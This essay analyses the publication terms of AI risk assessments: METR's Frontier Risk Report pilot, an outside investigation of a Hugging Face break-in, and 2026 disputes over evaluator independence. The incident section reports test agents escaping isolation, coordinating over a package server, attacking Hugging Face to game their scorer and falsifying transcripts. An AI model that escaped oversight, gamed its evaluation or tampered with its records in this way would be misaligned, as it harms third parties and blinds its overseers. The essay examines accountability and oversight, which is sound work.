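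The report covers the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. These agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the company's efforts to find and shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

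### From questionnaire to publication

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. The findings describe the assessment window of February 16 to March 16.

METR put its questions to the companies in a questionnaire. Cotra (2026), who ran the process, recalls in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to plan its argument about risk before it asked anything, because every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR could ask whether a model was built to reason in an internal code instead of English, and all four companies answered that theirs were not. It could not ask a company to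 describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd. The METR team's contacts passed the answers to their superiors, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response". The public report may therefore lack something important that no company cut, because nobody knew to ask about it.

METR also used evidence besides these answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and a collection of incidents in which agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions. A METR researcher also spent weeks embedded at Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately.

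METR then wrote a private report for each participant. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR wrote the public report only after that. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, explicitly as notice rather than for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

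A company could therefore keep a fact out of the public report but could not veto the conclusion METR drew from it. This was an improvement on the gpt-oss-120b review, which METR had to submit to OpenAI for approval. METR also wrote the public text itself, whereas Brundage and colleagues would leave that to the company. But they would have an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions, while in the pilot the companies made the final decisions about their own information.

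METR released the report as a web page and a PDF, announced it in a thread on X and posted the executive summary on Substack. The chapters of evidence take up pages 11 to 41 of the PDF. Outsiders can look up the system cards and other literature that METR cites, and can try the public models it tested but not the internal ones. They have to rely on the companies' statements about matters such as how the models reason.

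To METR's credit, the Substack version of the summary includes a long footnote on the weaknesses of the process, and many people read only the summary. In the progress report for its supporters, METR calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date but doesn't mention the redactions or the companies' right to withdraw.

### Keeping the material secret in the meantime

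The report came out more than nine weeks after the assessment window ended, a long delay for a finding that METR expected to go out of date within months. METR had to keep the companies' information secret, even from most of its own staff, until the companies approved it.

METR has described its confidentiality rules as they stood on February 17, the day after the window opened. It sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and applies them to its relationships with developers as well as to model access. Only the researchers who evaluate a non-public model may generate or read its output. They call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips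 and near misses.

Some of the rules also limit what the public can learn informally. Staff may not comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. They should also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to something, because a listener who hears "no" about one model and "no comment" about another can infer that METR has access to the second. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that handles other people's secrets, but they also prevent staff from hinting at a fact that a company has redacted or correcting a journalist who has guessed wrong about it.

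Secrecy probably also made the analysis worse. Cotra writes that for months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the information behind the report. Once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to a wider range of peers, many new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up. By then the companies had already answered the questionnaire, so it was probably too late for METR to ask any better questions those peers suggested.

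### The redaction summary statement

METR states at the start of the report that, except where it explicitly notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company. Readers who trust METR can therefore assume that nothing it considered important was redacted from passages without a note.

METR explains in the footnote that it marked only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that this was a subjective judgement. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not mark those cuts.

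A reader may need details that METR's conclusion does not depend on. Suppose METR knows of five cases in which agents deceived their users, and the companies allow it to publish one. METR could truthfully say that its conclusion does not depend on any one of the other four, because it would still hold if that one were removed. But a reader who sees only one case has much less reason than METR to believe that the behaviour is common, so the published argument would be weaker than the one that convinced METR.

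The statement also applies only to information that METR received and a company then removed. It does not cover answers that a company's lawyers had already made vague, or anything METR itself left out. METR says it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is ordinary good practice, but readers would not learn of these claims from the redaction summary, because no company redacted them.

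In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra suggests a standard: outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but as far as possible they should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. The redaction summary mostly meets the need for honesty but does little about judgement, because METR decides which omissions matter and readers cannot review that decision without seeing what was left out.

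METR has kept using such statements, including in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the wording has changed with the contracts. The statement in the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues is the easiest to interpret because Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, when Anthropic redacted heavily, METR said that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions, and that some were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

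The May wording makes an exception for anything noted in the report, so it would have been true in both cases. It guarantees that METR has marked the important gaps, but readers have to search the report to learn how large those gaps are. A count of redactions by company and subject would give a better idea of the scale and reveal few secrets.

### Silent exit

Until a company approved the release of any of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part. The private report came before that approval, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

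This can distort the published record. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies, finds a serious weakness at four, and then publishes an accurate report on every company that stays.

| Companies that withdraw | Companies left in the report | Of these, companies with a serious weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 (40 per cent) |
| Two of the four with a weakness | 8 | 2 (25 per cent) |
| All four with a weakness | 6 | 0 |
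| Two with a weakness and three without | 5 | 2 (40 per cent) |

If all four withdraw, the evaluator can truthfully write that it found no serious weakness at any participating company. Withdrawals do not always bias the report, as the last row shows. If companies leave for reasons unrelated to the findings, such as a merger or a cautious new lawyer, the report covers fewer companies, but the proportion with serious weaknesses stays about right. The report becomes biased when companies with bad results are more likely to leave, and they have the most to gain from leaving.

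A redaction summary cannot correct for this, because METR worded it to cover "participating companies", which excludes any company that has left. METR's staff could not correct for it either without breaking the promise of silence.

METR concluded that agents at the four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. If a fifth company had dropped out, the first finding would still hold, but the second would apply only to the companies that stayed. A reader who extends the second finding to the whole industry has to assume that no company with much weaker safeguards is missing. Nothing in METR's summary suggests that a company left, but the summary would look the same if one had left silently.

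The option to withdraw may also have affected the report even if no company used it. An evaluator who knows that a company can still withdraw has a reason not to contest every redaction, and METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting one.

Naming the participants before the work starts would let everyone see who leaves, but a company that fears a bad result may then refuse to join, and METR would learn nothing about it. If companies can leave silently, METR at least sees a company's information before the company goes, and the company receives some findings it can act on. A compromise would be to publish only the number of companies that began and the number that finished. With so few frontier developers, though, journalists would probably soon identify the missing one.

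### Findings without a company's name

METR stated its main conclusions for the participants as a group and tried not to invite salient comparisons of their capabilities or safety. It did not pool everything, since an appendix has a section on the information that Anthropic provided.

Pooling the findings withholds information from readers only where the companies differ. All four said that their models were not built to reason in an internal code, so readers know what Meta said. But METR's progress report also describes the monitoring systems as being of variable quality, and neither a customer choosing between the four companies nor an official deciding where to look first can tell from this whose system is the worst. The company with the worst system is also under less public pressure to improve, because each of the four can let people assume that METR meant one of the others.

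Pooling also makes it harder for developers to learn from one another. Cotra says that competitors find it very difficult, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what is public. To copy a rival's safety measure and test whether it works on their own systems, they need to know in some detail what the rival did. A description that specific is very hard to anonymise, and without the detail it is of little use to anyone else.

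The argument for pooling is that it protects candid companies. Companies had privately reported some of the incidents that METR counted. Suppose one developer searches its logs thoroughly and reports twelve incidents, while another hardly looks and reports two. A table that named them would mislead readers by making the first seem six times as dangerous, and would give that company good reason to search less thoroughly next time.

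Something like this happened to Anthropic on a small scale. It let a METR researcher test its monitoring from the inside, and METR named Anthropic when it published the weaknesses the researcher found. The other three companies had no comparable test, so readers know less about their monitoring and may wrongly conclude that it is better.

Evaluators should therefore decide whether to name companies based on how they got the information. For tests that METR ran on every company's model, comparing the results by name would be fair and useful. But if the numbers depend on how hard each company looked, pooling them is more accurate until every company has to look equally hard. METR treated both kinds of evidence with the same caution, apparently as much to keep the companies cooperating as to be accurate.

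### What METR says about its own position

METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions along the way. METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work. But it could lose its access, without which it could not write reports of this kind.

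METR accepted the terms mostly for practical reasons. The process had no established template, and staff at each company put substantial effort into working one out. In return for accepting the terms, METR got more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had in earlier engagements. METR concedes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" but stands by its conclusions. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

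A reader who commented on the Substack summary drew a harsher conclusion, that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. If so, a company can leave whenever it dislikes a result, and the evaluator will soften its findings to keep the company from leaving. The pilot is some evidence against the strong form of this objection, because METR told the public that agents inside four of the world's leading AI companies might plausibly start running without permission, and all four companies let it use their information to say so.

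That evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the conclusion embarrassed no company more than the others. A better test would be a private report that made one company look much worse than its rivals. Under the pilot's terms, the public would hear about such a case only if the company chose to stay. The objection is therefore a sound criticism of the design, even if no company left and METR softened nothing that mattered. METR was open about the terms, so readers can see the problem, but this openness gives METR no more power to keep a company in the pilot.

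METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Besides the pilot, it lists one other risk assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026, which matches its assessment of research acceleration at a single company, Anthropic. Its current proposals also describe working with one developer at a time to analyse the developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Readers of a single-company report know which company the findings are about, but the company still controls the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions in November showed.

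## The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in: a long public report on records that stayed private

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test gives each agent a program to break into, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a server that stored software packages, and agents also used that server to reach the internet. Over the next few days, roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it to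 its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

METR's earlier reviews relied largely on documents and answers that companies had prepared. This time, outsiders could read what the agents had written and see what they had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on August 26. Hjalmar Wijk works with Cotra at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

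### The terms

The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

OpenAI set the period to investigate as June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, but the authors had no mandate to check this. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. Greenblatt (2026) reposted the team's summary thread under the same title. The thread gives July 7 to 13 as the period OpenAI had defined, so people who read only this short version got a different idea of the scope.

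The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The authors could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's investigation or its planned fixes. The investigation also excluded the message boards agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure.

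Shortly before, METR had called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, a news site, the investigations were to focus on what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The agreement covered the agents' reasoning but not how training had produced it. It also left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

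The question OpenAI added is about a test that other people had built. The authors answer that the test did contribute, because its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended, and an agent given an impossible task searches widely for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it means that the outsiders examined the test's role and not the role of OpenAI's training, which readers know about only from OpenAI.

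METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed at the start to let the team describe the scope and terms of its work, but could redact any other non-public information. The two sides negotiated wording to mark redactions, and a redaction summary statement covers any that are not marked.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, replying four times to the six versions the authors sent between August 1 and 21. The authors say they made corrections in response and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In the gpt-oss-120b review, METR had described the one material edit OpenAI asked for, but this report gives only the kinds of edits, so readers cannot tell which passages, if any, became milder. The authors add in a footnote that the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents affected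 their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

### What the authors saw and what readers received

| Evidence | What the authors had | What readers received |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' unedited reasoning | Up to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, more in paraphrase, and counts of how many agents did what |
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, which made up over 70,000 messages and files | Some quoted messages, charts of activity by hour and type, and totals |
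| OpenAI staff | Talks with nine researchers | Scattered statements, mostly attributed to OpenAI as a whole |
| Analysis | Scripts, AI searches and over a thousand pages of AI-written findings | A description of the methods, with many of the text patterns used to sort messages |

The investigators could not query the internal research model that made up about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data, and several times they got it.

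OpenAI limited the public report to 30 excerpts to protect its intellectual property; the private version had over 100. The authors put paraphrases in curly brackets and mark the parts they were unsure of. In one case they left out a paraphrase because they did not understand the original well enough. The paraphrasing is careful, but it cannot show whether an agent was joking, hesitating or determined, which is what much of the report is about.

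The methods appendix does not link to transcripts, message-board entries or analysis code. A web edition adds interactive charts where readers can filter the messages by type of work and look up individual agents.

Some of the redactions cover the report's methods. When an agent's virtual machine restarted, part of its record was lost. The authors first calculated that these gaps made up 7.5 per cent of the time the agents ran after finding the board. They thought this overstated the lost activity, which they put at 3 to 4 per cent. OpenAI redacted how they estimated the length of the gaps and why they thought the first figure was too high, so readers cannot check the correction.

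### Checking the count of messages

The authors explain at length where the total of over 70,000 messages and files comes from. OpenAI copied about 20 million entries from the part of the package server that held the main board. About 1.2 million of these start with "zz", the letters the agents used to begin their messages. Outsiders can't check either number. The authors had only the 1.2 million entries, and examined the others with the help of an OpenAI researcher who had access to them.

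Most of the 1.2 million entries are fragments of files that agents had cut up to share. The report sorts the entries with text patterns, largely written by AI agents. A programmer can try the printed patterns on the messages the report quotes. The report describes one of these messages, which starts with "zzR_", as an assignment to other agents, but the printed patterns would classify it as information-sharing. That would change the breakdown by type but not the total.

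Readers can also check the sums. The categories add up to 1,200,597, the stated number of entries, and the 4,489 decoded files and 1,366 incomplete or corrupted ones add up to the stated 5,855. The number of messages other than files differs between the table of categories (70,677) and the main text (about 63,000). Both fit "over 70,000" once a reader adds the files and the few thousand messages that the authors think they missed. However, recounting the messages would require access to the entries.

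An outsider can therefore examine the reasoning behind the figure but cannot reproduce it. Putting the raw board online would have been dangerous, because agents used it to share working credentials and attack tools. A list of times, message types and coded sender names would have been much less dangerous, and would have let other researchers redraw the charts.

### Records that the company selected

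On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On August 3 they proposed a broader set. They were willing to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing, and OpenAI chose that option. During the second visit, they tried to trace a sample of messages to the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30 per cent, and invited them back to study about 1,200 transcripts, selected this time with a simple search for agents that had handled the board's messages.

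The larger set changed the findings. The authors had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one directing hundreds of others. Only then did they also learn that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, at least 96 of them. Every case they found was small and obvious, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. If OpenAI had published after the second visit, the report would have acknowledged its gaps but still been wrong about some of what had happened.

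To test the final set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the origin of each. It found the exact action behind 93 and a certain or likely author for nearly all the others. The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90 per cent of it. The published breakdown adds up to 101 messages, a harmless slip. But with one author missing out of 100, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to about 94.5 per cent, so this small sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95".

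It is still a good check because it compares two kinds of record. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of some important agents, the board would have contained messages with no matching transcripts. OpenAI supplied both records, so it could in theory have altered both, but that would have been far harder than leaving out a few files.

### An AI model as analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on the same model.

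The analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents with no benefit to themselves. They rated each passage they found from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up the results. The authors checked what they could by hand, but for three of the twelve searches they did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

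Wijk and colleagues found a number of errors by the analysis agents. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In the most worrying example, an analysis agent described how an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository under an innocent description, but did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analysis agent had lied, but they are not confident that they would have detected it.

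How much it matters that the records stayed private depends on the claim. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the authors estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of predictions were within five minutes. The test favours stretches with many known times, and the worst miss was about nine hours. But OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates held up well against them.

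There is no such answer key for the agents' motives. By one count, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts; earlier counts with looser criteria gave around 50 per cent. The finding that agents only rarely tried to deceive humans is the most exposed to the analyst's bias, because it depends on searches by a model that often uncritically adopted the view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed this problem and say the searches could have missed much stronger examples.

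They also say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI, which is surely right. But the models named in the appendix are all from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and a model from another developer might not have been biased in the same way. Investigators could also plant invented deceptive passages among the real ones and count how many the analysis agents report, which would give readers at least an error rate instead of only anecdotes.

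### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the report as 37 pages of almost nothing but text, with no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference earlier that month. The report also leaves out the exact prompt the agents received. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does quote some messages and reasoning.

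OpenAI covers much more of the story, including its own failures. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders linked it to agents using the package server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In training, the model behind most of the attack had increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch, and was sometimes rewarded for it. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

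These facts matter most for judging OpenAI, and the public has to take the company's word for them. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to confirm them and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but it also says it hired them to assist its lawyers.

The two reports do not always agree where they overlap. OpenAI says an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. OpenAI also says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but Wijk and colleagues had no chance to address this.

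The most important difference concerns the motive. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task. The agents had read a published paper about the test and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. The technical report omits this explanation, though OpenAI's blog post gives both. A company that believes the agents were after solutions will try to hide the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents that could already produce them.

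### Whether the investigation was independent

The forecaster Peter Wildeford criticised the arrangement, saying its terms ruled out real independence. The terms strongly support this criticism. OpenAI set the dates, had to approve every question, supplied all the records and the model that analysed them, and could remove any non-public fact. It will also decide whether to invite the same people after the next incident, and the authors concede that a related worry influenced their drafting. By contrast, federal investigators of a plane crash in the United States can legally demand evidence and do not need the airline's consent to ask a question.

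The authors think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They consider it very valuable to involve independent researchers early, as OpenAI did while its own inquiry was still under way and its staff were unusually busy. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice extended the work when they pointed out gaps. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that OpenAI was under no obligation to publish this level of detail. Under stricter terms it might have refused, and the public would have had only the company's account.

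OpenAI had also given up some of its control in advance. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would publish their terms, scope and findings. After that, it could not have withdrawn unnoticed, whereas the companies in the Frontier Risk Report pilot could. The investigators' right to describe gaps in the evidence also proved valuable. OpenAI at first declined to assemble a broader set of transcripts, but changed its mind after the investigators wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events.

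Wildeford's objection is therefore strongest on the choice of what to investigate. Within the seven questions, the investigators reached conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI and differed from its own, and nothing suggests that OpenAI dictated any of them. But they could not ask why the company took until July 20 to notice, or whether training would produce the same behaviour again. The case sets a good precedent for access but a poor one for scope, because another developer could follow it exactly, choose a less revealing week and a narrower list of questions, and still announce that outsiders had investigated.

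## The 2026 dispute over who controls what evaluators publish

OpenAI set most of the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Less than three weeks after the investigators' report came out, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access, and both companies said evaluators should control their own reports. By October, people familiar with the negotiations had told Reuters the companies wanted a great deal of control over publication.

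### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

The older terms strictly limited what evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts with evaluators who tested models before release. One excerpt allowed evaluators to use their work in non-commercial research and academic publications if they got OpenAI's written approval in advance and disclosed nothing confidential without its written permission.

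The definition of confidential information included unreleased models and everything they produced, even the evaluator's own results from testing them. A model counted as unreleased if it was not publicly available on the proposed publication date. Evaluators might therefore be able to publish results on a model after its launch, but they needed special permission to publish anything about a model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

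Another excerpt made the contract's terms confidential too, so an evaluator who followed it strictly could not have told readers that OpenAI had approved the text. In practice OpenAI allowed some openness about this, since METR had described the approval requirement in its gpt-oss-120b review a month earlier. A third, more lenient excerpt exempted noncommercial research on models that were already generally available, and most of its confidentiality duties ended after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI said it reviewed and approved publications to protect confidential information and ensure their accuracy.

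### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that AI developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He also argued for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out this line as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

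The essay appeared on September 12. Nolan (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that the evaluators' access would be permanent. Amodei also wanted evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access", and within days OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

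Both phrases leave room for interpretation. A company could let an evaluator publish every key finding unedited and still remove the supporting evidence, and "editorial independence" might mean only that the company doesn't rewrite sentences. OpenAI gave some idea of the exceptions it had in mind on September 22, when it published a document on what it wanted from outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document said access should let assessors challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. The document also said that developers would get time to fix findings before publication and could request redactions.

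### What Reuters reported, and how the companies answered

On October 13, 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two anonymous people familiar with the discussions. The sources said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

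Citing the same story, Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. The demands may therefore have been an opening position that the companies partly gave up before the public heard of it.

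The companies disputed parts of this account but confirmed others. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. The companies' own statements therefore show that both had some control over publication, but only the anonymous sources describe how much control they asked for in private.

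OpenAI's answer was a real change from its 2025 contracts, which required written approval of the text. Anthropic's answer is harder to reconcile with the record. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports by then, yet Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review they published that same month. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, so it may have been describing what it did rather than what its contracts allowed.

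Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

### The agreements of November 16

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would study whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, would examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would help monitor and debug training.

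The announcement covers settling disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", and how long evaluators wait before they publish. Apollo Research and Transluce disclosed further conditions themselves. Their terms are much more favourable to readers than the strictest of the 2025 excerpts, with one important exception.

| | Strictest 2025 excerpts | Apollo Research, 2026 | Transluce, 2026 |
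|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Only with OpenAI's written approval | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations | One report, over which Transluce has editorial control |
| What OpenAI can keep out | Confidential information, including results on unreleased models | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
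| What the evaluator can say about the restrictions | The terms are confidential | The conditions of the work, and how redactions affect the conclusions | The conditions of the work, refused requests for access, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The exception is the ban on results about internal-only models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read that model's unedited reasoning, but the public report will cover only released models. If they find that the internal model deceives its users and the released ones don't, readers will learn only about the released ones. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model. A similar model could be the most dangerous one Transluce examines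 and still be missing from its report.

Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. People who can question OpenAI's executives will therefore at least see what is redacted from the public version. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions or access to the committee. But the public has no comparable assurance that anyone will act on what the committee reads.

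Apollo Research's most unusual condition is that it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could ask for the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer said.

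Such a rule is reasonable in one respect, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence a company is least able to prepare in advance. Lawyers vetted companies' answers for METR's Frontier Risk Report. A conversation with an engineer avoids that vetting at first, but OpenAI can still vet what the engineer said when Apollo wants to publish it.

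Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within the selected training run. That gives METR more freedom than the fixed list of questions in the Hugging Face investigation did. METR had also published a short summary of a 61-page internal report on OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work proceeds, but its assessments are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Such work may make the models safer, but outsiders should not expect to learn from it whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

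### Whether the agreements keep the promises

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, without mentioning the September pledge. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger promise, but hopes the pilot will be a step towards keeping it.

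In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

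OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Ahmad wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That is compatible with Von Arx's complaint, because an evaluator can have access to an unreleased model without knowing what the people who trained it are worried about.

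These criticisms are mainly about access, but access also affects what becomes public. If a message expressing worry never reaches the evaluator, it stays unpublished without anyone having to redact it. Transluce's right to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined is therefore valuable, although Transluce can only request material it knows or suspects exists.

The promise of "editorial independence" comes closer to being kept than the promise of employee-like access. Transluce controls its text, and both Transluce and Apollo Research can tell readers about their restrictions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these disclosure rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot. But "editorially independent" is a generous description of an evaluator that may not report any results about certain models, even with confidential details disguised.

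Anthropic can claim to have kept the wording of Amodei's pledge if "key findings" means conclusions. METR's November assessment was heavily redacted, but METR could still state its main conclusions about risk without editorial control. Readers who took the pledge to mean they could check those conclusions got much less than they expected.

### Comment, removal, approval and choice

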